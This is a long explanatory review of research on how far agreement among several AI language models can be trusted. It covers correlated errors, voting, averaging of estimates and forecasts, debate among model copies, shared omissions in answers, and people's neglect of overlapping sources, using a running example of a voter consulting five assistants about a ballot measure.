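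The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on newer models is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together are worth 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If their errors follow the varying-difficulty pattern, a unanimous answer from these three would be right about 96% of the time, compared with 99.9% if they were independent. The 96% is an estimate, and the true figure could be higher if some of the labels are wrong.

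The effective number of votes doesn't measure accuracy. In the same study, a mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models was worth 3.8 votes, nearly three times as many as the trio, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the trio's.

### Five models and 63,529 software packages

Most of these studies use test questions that researchers prepared in advance, but Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, used a panel for a practical task with no answer key. Before organisations can replace encryption that future quantum computers could break, they must find out which of their programs use encryption. The researchers asked five small models, which they ran on their own machines, whether each package in Fedora Linux was cryptographically relevant, and took a majority vote. All five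 gave a readable answer for 63,529 packages.

With no answer key, the researchers couldn't calculate an error correlation for the whole set, so they analyzed the votes instead. The models voted yes 8.2% of the time. If they had voted independently, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38, but it was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. Dividing the five votes by 3.1 gives the equivalent of about 1.6 independent votes.

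That figure isn't comparable with the 2.2 for the nine-model panel because it combines shared mistakes with shared correct judgments, as the simulated hiring described earlier did. Five perfect models would vote identically on every package, so this method would count them as one model.

To check accuracy, Hirsch and colleagues examined 390 packages by hand, 65 for each possible number of yes votes from none to five. At first the majority was right on 73% of them and the best single model on 76%. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each model, both reached 85%, and the majority scored slightly higher on a measure that balances missed packages against false alarms. These later scores are probably too high, because the researchers improved the prompts using the same 390 packages. The sample also contains far more split votes than the full collection, so the percentages don't apply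 to Fedora as a whole.

### The kind of question matters

How often a unanimous panel is wrong can vary greatly with the kind of question. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different companies to solve each problem once. On 500 mathematics problems, the four agreed 85% of the time, and about two of those roughly 425 answers were wrong. On 60 harder competition problems, every unanimous answer was right. But unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

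The two low figures may be too pessimistic, because something in the set-up may have lowered the models' scores. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 48% in a separate study, Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* On MMLU-Pro the panel scored 46%, while the best model in Chen's tests scored 85%. However, the wrong answers Liu inspected on GPQA look like real shared errors, such as every model reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

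The worst results come from asking one model repeatedly, as some users do by pressing the button for a new answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a medical exam. All eight matched on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert questions where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model isn't necessarily safer. Ding found that GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate on GPQA. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

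Mathematics is safer partly because a wrong answer can be almost any number, so models that err rarely land on the same one. Liu turns this into a formula for how often a panel is unanimous and wrong:

P(unanimous and wrong) = P(all M models are wrong) × s^M

Here M is the number of models, and s is the chance that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. The first factor comes from the varying-difficulty formula used earlier. Across seven tests, the predictions differed from the actual rates by 0.9 percentage points on average.

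Suppose the voter's five assistants are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. All five are then wrong on 3.9% of questions. If she asks whether the measure would raise the tax, there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and a unanimous answer is right 93.5% of the time, as before. If she asks how much the tax would rise, and an assistant that errs gives the most tempting wrong figure half the time, all five give that figure on only one thirty-second of the questions they all get wrong. A unanimous answer is then right about 99.8% of the time. If a campaign has made one wrong figure widely known, s could be close to 1 for that question too.

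## When does pooling several models beat using the best one?

Pooling models can mean taking a vote, averaging their estimates or having them discuss a question before they answer. Studies that report a benefit often compare the pool with its average member, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random. But the voter could ask the assistant with the best record, so she needs to know whether a pool beats its best member.

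A vote gives a different answer from the best model only when the other models outvote it. Sometimes they correct a mistake, and sometimes they overrule a right answer:

gain from voting = P(best model wrong, vote right) − P(best model right, vote wrong)

Whether this is positive depends on how strong the other models are, which questions they miss and which wrong answers they give.

### What the other models must contribute

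Suppose the voter's best assistant is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, and she adds two that are each right 60% of the time. Even if all three err independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time. When the two weaker assistants both disagree with the best one, they win the vote, even though their combined evidence favors their answer by only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 and the best assistant's favors the other answer by 9 to 1. The majority would be as accurate as the best assistant if the weaker two were each right 75% of the time, because their combined odds would then be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. If each were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 93% of the time.

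That improvement disappears if the other two assistants also miss every question the best one misses. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time and their other mistakes are independent. They can never correct the best assistant, and on about 1% of questions they outvote it when it is right. The vote is then right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the best assistant alone.

When models make different mistakes, a unanimous answer is safer, and a divided panel's vote is also more likely to be right. Suppose five assistants each independently have a 40% chance of answering a hard question correctly. If it is a yes/no question, the majority is right only 32% of the time. If it asks for a figure, and no two assistants ever make the same mistake, two right answers are enough to win the vote. The most common answer is then right about 71% of the time, with one answer picked at random when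 all five differ.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without web access 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 models was correct on 84.3%, which was better than the average model (74.6%) and 11 of the 15 individual models, but worse than the top four.

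Gemini missed 29 questions and the vote missed 48. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including 43 of the 48 that the vote missed. The researchers conclude that the collective "knows" the answer and that voting fails to recover it. But at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence of what the models know.

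The researchers blame shared errors. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed would score 100%, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted such questions. The 87% therefore can't be compared directly with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models.

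The models' accuracy also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the vote counted them equally. That alone can't explain the result. If 15 models with these accuracies had erred independently, at least eight would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The weaker models probably shared mistakes that the stronger ones avoided, and outvoted them. A vote among only the four strongest models would help test this.

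Voting could not help with some of the questions. Two of the ten hardest depended on a 2014 government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data.

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave voting a better chance by selecting the best panel. They tried every possible panel of five from eight small open models on half of their questions, which covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and tested the best panel on the other half. That panel was right on 83.2% of the questions, 22 percentage points above its average member, but its strongest member scored 86.8% and beat it in all ten repetitions. A second panel, of five models with similar numbers of parameters, scored 7.8 points above its average member and 2.5 points below its best.

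Researchers also pool models to grade other models' answers. The nine-model panel described earlier picked the better of two replies less accurately than its best member. Manrique and colleagues graded answers to 737 free-text questions on Colombian law by averaging the scores of two judge models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1. GLM 5.2 was also one of the models being tested, but legal experts who scored a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judges did. Two judges that share an error can still rank models correctly if the error shifts every model's score by about the same amount.

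### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Unlike voting, averaging can produce a better answer than any of the models gave, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Researchers study this with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drink. They usually measure errors in powers of ten. If the true figure is 1,000 and two models answer 100 and 10,000, each is off by one power of ten, but their geometric mean is exactly right.

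Measured this way, the error of the averaged answer is never larger than the models' mean error. If one model is too high by one power of ten and the other by two, their average is too high by 1.5, which equals their mean error. If one is too high and the other too low, the average is off by less than their mean error. So when a study of averaging reports that the pool beat its average member, the only new information is the size of the gain.

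An average removes only the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* splits the error of a model's answer into its overall bias μ, an error specific to the question that recurs every time the model answers it, and a random part. If the question-specific errors have variance A and the random part has variance B, the average of N answers has

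expected squared error = μ² + A + B/N

For a typical model of the 15 tested, A made up about 91% of A + B. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error, measured in powers of ten, by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. When the true figure is far from two million, they therefore tend to miss it in the same direction. This pattern accounted for only about a sixth of the question-specific error, and removing it left most of the overlap between models' errors in place.

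The study tested 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. A typical mixture had 6% less error than its members did when each worked in a team of its own copies, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among mixtures of five, the error depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how strongly their errors were correlated (−0.10).

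Pooling succeeded most clearly in another paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, which used the same questions. They averaged one answer from each of the five similarly sized models that had lost in the vote, all of which were close in strength. The average was off by 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best single model and 2.08 for the worst. The Fermi comparison left out gpt-oss-20b. Part of the measured error comes from the answer key, which, for example, gives one person's number of ancestors as 2 × 10⁹⁰. On 144 of the 529 questions, the models' middle estimate differed from the key by more than three powers of ten.

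An error of 1.45 powers of ten is a factor of about 28, so even the best average was a poor estimate. If the voter wanted to know how much the measure would raise, averaging her assistants' guesses would help only if some were too high and others too low.

### Forecasts and the 50% benchmark

Forecasting is another task that suits averaging. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 language models' probabilities on 31 yes/no questions in a forecasting tournament. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The study also compared the median with a human crowd, so it doesn't show whether the median beat the best model.

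Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If one model gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. Their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. As with the Fermi estimates, the average forecast's score is never worse than the average of the models' individual scores.

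A model trained after an event may have memorized the outcome, so Douven based his main comparison on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended. He also used 160 older questions to train two programs to combine the 15 forecasts. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network.

| Method, on the 94 newer questions | Brier score |
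|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Median of the models | 0.343 |
| Average of the models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Two-model formula | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both trained programs scored better than every individual model, but the neural network did worse than always answering 50%, and the logistic regression did only slightly better than that. Douven takes the result as evidence that a crowd of models can be wiser than its members. The individual models were evidently too confident, though, and some of the gain may come from making their forecasts less extreme. The two-model formula converts the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts into a probability that is always between 27% and 73%, which protects it from the heaviest penalties.

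Caution is only part of the explanation, because the logistic regression also learned something about which events were likelier. It gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average, which is no better than chance. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight was correlated with how much its errors differed from the others' (0.48) and had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation is weak evidence.

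People may want a pool even if the best model would beat it, because choosing a model by its record on old questions could easily leave them with a mediocre one. In Douven's data, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original 208 questions, many of which the newer models could have remembered, but ninth on the 94 newer ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 14th to sixth. The plain average of all 15 models on the 208 questions scored 0.266, slightly better than the best single model (0.273) but again worse than always answering 50%.

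The Manifold market did far better than any model. Douven compared each model with the market's price on the date that model's training data ended, so that neither had later news. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. He points out that the people in the 2024 tournament each made one forecast at a single time, whereas Manifold's traders respond to one another's bets and choose questions they know something about.

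### Learning when the majority is wrong

A program trained on many sets of answers might learn when to choose the minority answer. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) tests this with three small open models. For each answer, the program records its similarity to the other answers, how good its reasoning looks, the model's stated confidence, and that model's accuracy on similar questions. It then estimates the chance that each answer is right and picks the most likely one.

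Kallem reports that a program for pooling several models' answers averaged 60.3% accuracy across four tests, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. Most of the improvement came from information about how similar the answers were to one another. In one version of the program, removing this information lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

These results need independent confirmation, because several details in the paper don't fit together. Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. In one case study, most of the three models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others reject it, which is impossible. The best single model scored 41.8% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, but the small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaged 83.1% on it. The idea is still reasonable. With an answer key, a program can learn that one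 model is more reliable on mathematics or that two others tend to repeat each other's mistakes, but the voter has no answer key for ballot measures.

### Choosing members for what they add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if models err independently and each does better than chance, someone who can ask only, say, five models does best by choosing the five most accurate. When errors are correlated, they instead choose models by mutual information, which measures how much the models' answers together reduce uncertainty about the right answer.

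Their method starts with the most informative model and keeps adding the one that would contribute the most new information. For yes/no questions on which a model is equally reliable whether the truth is yes or no, the contribution of a new model is

new information = I(truth; its answer) − I(its answer; earlier answers) + I(its errors; earlier errors)

where I is the mutual information between two things, in bits. The first term is what the model would tell you on its own. The second subtracts its overlap with the answers you already have, and the third corrects for the part of that overlap that comes from shared errors.

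For example, a model that is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits on its own. An exact copy of it would contribute 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0 bits. A second model with the same accuracy and independent errors would contribute 0.28 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.18 bits, which is less than the first because the two often agree.

The researchers tested this on 8,366 true/false items made from medical exam questions, with 12 models to choose from. In a typical run, when models were chosen by accuracy, the first four were all from OpenAI. Choosing by information selected GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini was right only 73% of the time. A simpler rule that used only the first two terms of the formula gave too much weight to avoiding overlap and picked two of the weakest models early.

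The gains were small. On the medical items, the five models chosen for information were wrong 16.3% of the time, the five most accurate models 17.0%, and GPT-5-chat alone 16.9% in one run. The panel chosen for information was therefore barely better than its best member, and the panel of the most accurate models was no better. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, six well-chosen models were wrong 14.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 alone about 15%.

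Adding more models eventually made the pool worse. On MMLU, all 13 models together were wrong 17.1% of the time. The main cause was how the researchers combined the answers. They looked up how often each pattern of yeses and noes had gone with a true statement in the past, but 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, and many of those had rarely or never occurred.

### A limit on any panel

Even a perfect rule for combining the answers would leave some errors. Turkmen and colleagues suppose that each model has a hidden score for each question, part of which is common to all the models, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy α and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an ever-larger panel approaches

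Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Like Chen's tetrachoric figure, this ρ is a correlation between hidden scores and is usually higher than the error correlation. For models that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 3% when ρ is 0.2, 13% when it is 0.55 (the average that the researchers estimated on the medical items) and 19% when it is 0.9.

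Like the 85% ceiling in the varying-difficulty case, the limit exists because on some questions most models of this kind are wrong, no matter how many models are asked. The theorem assumes the best possible rule for combining the answers, so no other rule can beat the limit. But it also assumes that the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that their answers are the only evidence.

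### An error that one model repeats

Even when a second model wouldn't improve a vote, it can expose a mistake that the first makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer to each question and then sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

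Some automatic error detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a sign of error. On a set of science questions, one such detector rated Llama 3.1 8B's errors as more suspicious than its right answers 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied. For self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the rate was 46%, no better than guessing.

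A second model often doesn't share the first model's consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the others, Llama may have answered correctly, made a different mistake or given inconsistent answers, so the figure doesn't show how often it was right. It also can't be compared with the rates at which two models agree when both are wrong, because it includes questions that Llama got right.

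Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector by running the first model's answer through a second model. They trained a small program to predict from the second model's internal activity whether the answer was right. Combining this with the same kind of evidence from the first model raised the detector's success on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 79% to 87%. The second model didn't have to be stronger, since detection also improved by two points when Llama 3.2 3B checked answers from the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

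This method requires access to the models' internal workings and a set of questions with known answers, so the voter can't use it. But she can use the same difference between models by asking a second assistant. It may give a different figure for the tax where the first would only repeat its own, although she won't know which is right.

### When discussion spreads a mistake

Discussion might seem to solve that last problem, since the assistants could explain their reasons and settle on the better answer.

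Debate can raise accuracy a lot on problems whose steps the models can check. Fortuna and Bertalanič had five copies of a model answer school mathematics problems, then read one another's answers and revise twice. Average accuracy across 13 small models rose from 34% to 62%. The gain was about the same with one other copy (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6). The copies had to give their first answers before any explanation, so much of the gain probably came from the chance to work through the problem. A single copy given five times as much room to write improved by 12 points.

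On the same problems, accuracy after debate then fell by one point between groups of five and groups of 30. Across all five tests, it fell for six of the 13 models, rose for three and showed no clear change for four. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that when several copies make the same wrong intermediate step, the others become more likely to adopt it. They didn't trace individual debates to confirm this, but the false-passage experiments described earlier give it some support, since one misled copy sometimes persuaded two that had never seen the passage.

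In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, answering Fermi problems in rounds made copies of a model agree much more but barely improved their accuracy. These problems gave the models no steps to check. Three rounds reduced the spread among five copies of the same model by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with exactly the same number on at least half the questions. But the error specific to each question hardly changed. The group's final answer had only 2% less error than a single copy's first answer, despite using 15 times as much generated text.

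To find out how much of this small gain came from discussion, the researchers also had each copy revise its answer without seeing the others'. Accuracy improved by at least as much. The spread among the copies roughly doubled when they revised alone, but fell by more than three-quarters when they debated. In these experiments, reading other answers made the copies agree more, but any gain in accuracy came from the extra attempts. The study cites similar work from 2025 by Choi and colleagues, who found that most of the benefit of debate comes from voting on the answers rather than discussing them.

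All of these debates were between copies of one model. The researchers also tried debates among five different models, but their software misread some of the numbers the models passed to each other, and they drew no conclusion from the results. Different models might correct one another more often than copies do, since each can have information or a method the others lack.

If the voter's five assistants discuss the question before she sees their answers, five yeses may give her less information than a 3–2 split would have before the discussion. One assistant may have persuaded the others by quoting the clause that sets the tax rate or just by answering confidently, and she couldn't tell which from the final count.

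## What do models agree in leaving out?

Suppose the voter asks her five assistants to summarise the measure. All five correctly tell her that it would add a dollar to the cigarette tax, pay for schools and take effect in January. None of them mentions that rural clinics, which now receive part of the tax, would lose their share. If she depends on one of those clinics, all five summaries leave out what she most needs to know.

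This is a shared blind spot, meaning a fact, error or perspective that every model on a panel misses, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. Measures of error correlation can't detect this kind because none of the answers is wrong. A judge model that lists the panel's blind spots, as OpenRouter's does, would have to identify the clinics on its own.

Comparing summaries reveals a missing point only if at least one assistant includes it. Suppose six points are worth making, and five assistants each write a summary with room for three. If each assistant picked its three at random, any given point would be missing from all five about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If all five rank the points in the same order, the last three are missing every time.

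Many questions, including many political ones, have no single correct answer, but models may still agree on one. *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala* (Rowley, 2024) found five assistants nearly unanimous about which presidential candidate had the right policies. Such questions have no answer key, so researchers have to compare a model's answers with something else, such as other models' answers, people's answers or web pages.

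### Answers that resemble one another

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions, chosen from a collection of about 26,000 that people had put to a chatbot. It reports results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times, at settings that let its answers vary. The researchers ran the answers through an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with related content get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical passages and near 0 for unrelated ones.

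Answers from two different models to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. In the paper's best-known example, the 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the metaphors formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

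Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed the second group in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 other models, obtained 2,150 of the original team's, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new metaphors and 90.2% of the original ones, but weavers in only 13.6% and 3.3%. The rest used many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so using it as the example makes the hivemind claim look stronger than most of the other topics would.

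Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the comparison with unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a length, even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Two models that score 0.71 may therefore have little in common beyond the question. Some real convergence remains, though, because 20% to 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

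Similarity scores are also a poor way to detect shared errors. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, point out that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94. Assistants that disagreed about whether the measure raises the tax would therefore appear to agree almost completely. A high score may still indicate that their answers cover the same points, which is what matters for omissions, but it can't identify what they left out.

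Jiang and colleagues also didn't collect metaphors from people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Are people any more varied?

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different company. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork, another for a chain of associated words, and the third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

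Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers (one minus their similarity), so a higher figure means more variety.

| Test | Between two models | Between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

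Part of the difference comes from style. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the first test, the distances were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, which halves the gap. The people may have used chatbots, but this probably didn't distort the comparison much, because participants in older, in-person studies gave answers that were about as varied.

This is some evidence that five models would produce a narrower range of ideas than five people. However, the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, and finding uses for a fork is very different from summarising a ballot measure. Five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.44, about the same as models from different companies.

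### Counting the claims

Wright and colleagues avoided the problem with similarity scores by counting claims. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and phrased the request 200 ways for each topic. The models answered both from memory and with passages from the web, producing 1.7 million answers. A language model split the answers into about 70 million single claims, and another program grouped claims as equivalent when each implied the other.

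They then calculated what ecologists call Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure of how many species a habitat has that also considers how common each one is. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i,

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model makes only four different claims about the ballot measure. If it makes them equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the total and the other three for 5% each, its diversity is 1.8, slightly less than if it made only two claims equally often.

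A fair comparison also requires sampling each model equally thoroughly, because rare claims take longer to turn up. The researchers estimated this thoroughness, or coverage, mainly from the number of claims that had appeared only once. If that number is small, more answers would probably add few new claims. The researchers then cut the models' samples down to the same coverage.

The voter may reason in a similar way about her five summaries. They contain fifteen statements, and each of the three points appears five times. Since no point appears only once, her estimated coverage is 100%, and she may feel that she has seen everything. She has probably seen every point that these assistants tend to mention unprompted, but the estimate contains no information about points they never mention.

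As a baseline, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. These results had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any of the models. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers sampled the search results less thoroughly than the models.

Most models were much further behind. The average was about 940 when models answered from memory, and web passages raised it to about 1,600. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-5's score was more than five times GPT-4o's. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so keep returning to the same material, but they didn't test this.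 OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so the finding about size doesn't help to explain GPT-5's score.

The study's most direct evidence about omissions comes from Wikipedia. For topics tied to eight countries, the researchers checked which claims in the English and local-language articles also appeared in the models' English answers. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. Models could likewise leave out the measure's effect on the clinics if only a small local newspaper had reported it.

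### What a count of claims leaves open

A diversity score describes one model's range, so it can't show whether several models leave out the same things. Two models that each score 1,000 might make the same claims or entirely different ones. If the claims were different, a panel of both would cover far more than either model alone. Wright and colleagues found that the most common claims across all the models were broad, general facts about each topic, which suggests that models at least share the basics. A person who asks once will also see much less of a model's range than someone who asks in 200 different ways.

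The score doesn't measure truth either. A model that invented a new falsehood in every answer would score very well. Small models may owe some of their advantage to this, since they generally make more factual mistakes, but the study didn't test this. Web pages contain falsehoods too, so a higher score for Google doesn't mean its results were more accurate. The score also depends on how detailed the claims are. "The tax would rise" and "the tax would rise by a dollar" count as different claims, because the second implies the first but not the reverse.

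*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers, so false answers don't count. In the two domains tested, leading models often gave only a small, standard part of a large set of valid answers. Accuracy alone is therefore less likely to explain why their answers are so narrow.

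### A verdict on humanity

The survey of models' opinions about people, mentioned at the start, shows how easily a question can produce agreement. ModelCompare, an AI analytics firm, ran the survey in October 2026. According to NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'*, the prompt was "What is your most controversial take about humans?", with instructions to be honest and not to hedge. That wording invites a harsh generalisation, and 29 of the 35 answers fitted one theme.

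ModelCompare sorted the answers by hand, and the theme was broad enough to cover many familiar criticisms of people. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, describes it as putting group membership, social approval or self-justification above truth and principle. The models could also answer differently. One of Claude Opus 5.5's three answers was that people are kinder than they think, although its other two fit the majority theme.

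The survey also contains a small example of a shared omission. ModelCompare gave the same question to six image generators, and ten of their twelve pictures showed phone-addicted consumers ruining the planet. Tom's Guide noted that none of the 35 written answers made phones or the environment its main complaint. Someone who compared only the written answers would have had no sign that they all left out such a common criticism. UNIAN reports that ModelCompare cautioned that matching opinions aren't necessarily true.

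### When is an omission a fault?

Five good summaries of a ballot measure should have a lot in common. Most voters want to know how it would affect their taxes, and an assistant that opened with an obscure clause for the sake of variety would serve them badly. Five journalists with only three sentences each might also leave out the clinics. The omission is a fault only if the reader needed to know about them, and whether the voter did depends on facts about her that she may not have told the assistants.

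None of these studies applies such a standard. For ballot measures, researchers could ask people with different stakes in a measure, such as smokers, teachers and clinic staff, to list its important consequences, and then count how many no model mentioned. They would need to make the same count for summaries written by people to find out whether models' omissions overlap more than people's.

Omissions from a first answer may also be easy to fix. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a different prompt could bring out more of the rarer metaphors, because these were already present in the models' ordinary answers. When they asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

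Other attempts also had only a partial effect. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score. This raised the average distance between models on the unusual-uses test from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people. In *IDEAFix* (2026), more specific prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models stayed similar and concentrated heavily on digital technology.

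All three tested different first prompts, and a pointed follow-up question might do better. If the voter asks who would lose money under the measure, an assistant with the full text could well mention the clinics. But she has to think of the question, and five matching summaries give her little reason to. If the assistants all rely on a campaign page that doesn't mention the clinics, even the right question may not help, and she would have to read the measure herself or hear from someone who works at a clinic.

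## How do people read agreement and disagreement among AI systems?

Agreement among assistants does little harm to people who discount it properly. The voter might see five matching answers, suspect that the models share sources and habits, and trust them about as much as she would two independent opinions. Before chatbots were common, psychologists and economists used other kinds of repeated information to study whether people make this correction.

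### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average but could be far off in any one round. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could work out the other estimates from these, so both groups had the same information and should have made the same guesses. The second group was like someone who reads a press agency's report and then three newspapers that each combine it with their own reporting.

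In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which are A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the others. Someone who averaged those numbers would guess 9.88, which is too high because A's estimate is part of all four. Treating information from overlapping sources as if the sources were independent is called correlation neglect.

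Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect on a scale where 0 means correcting for the overlap completely and 1 means averaging the numbers as they stand. The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 in the group that saw separate ones, with 47 people in each. In the example, a score of 0.68 corresponds to a guess of about 9.2. The container in that round held 10 items, so double-counting happened to help there. But pay depended on accuracy, and over the whole experiment the group with overlapping numbers earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 for the other group. Raising the pay for accuracy barely changed the median score, which was 0.65.

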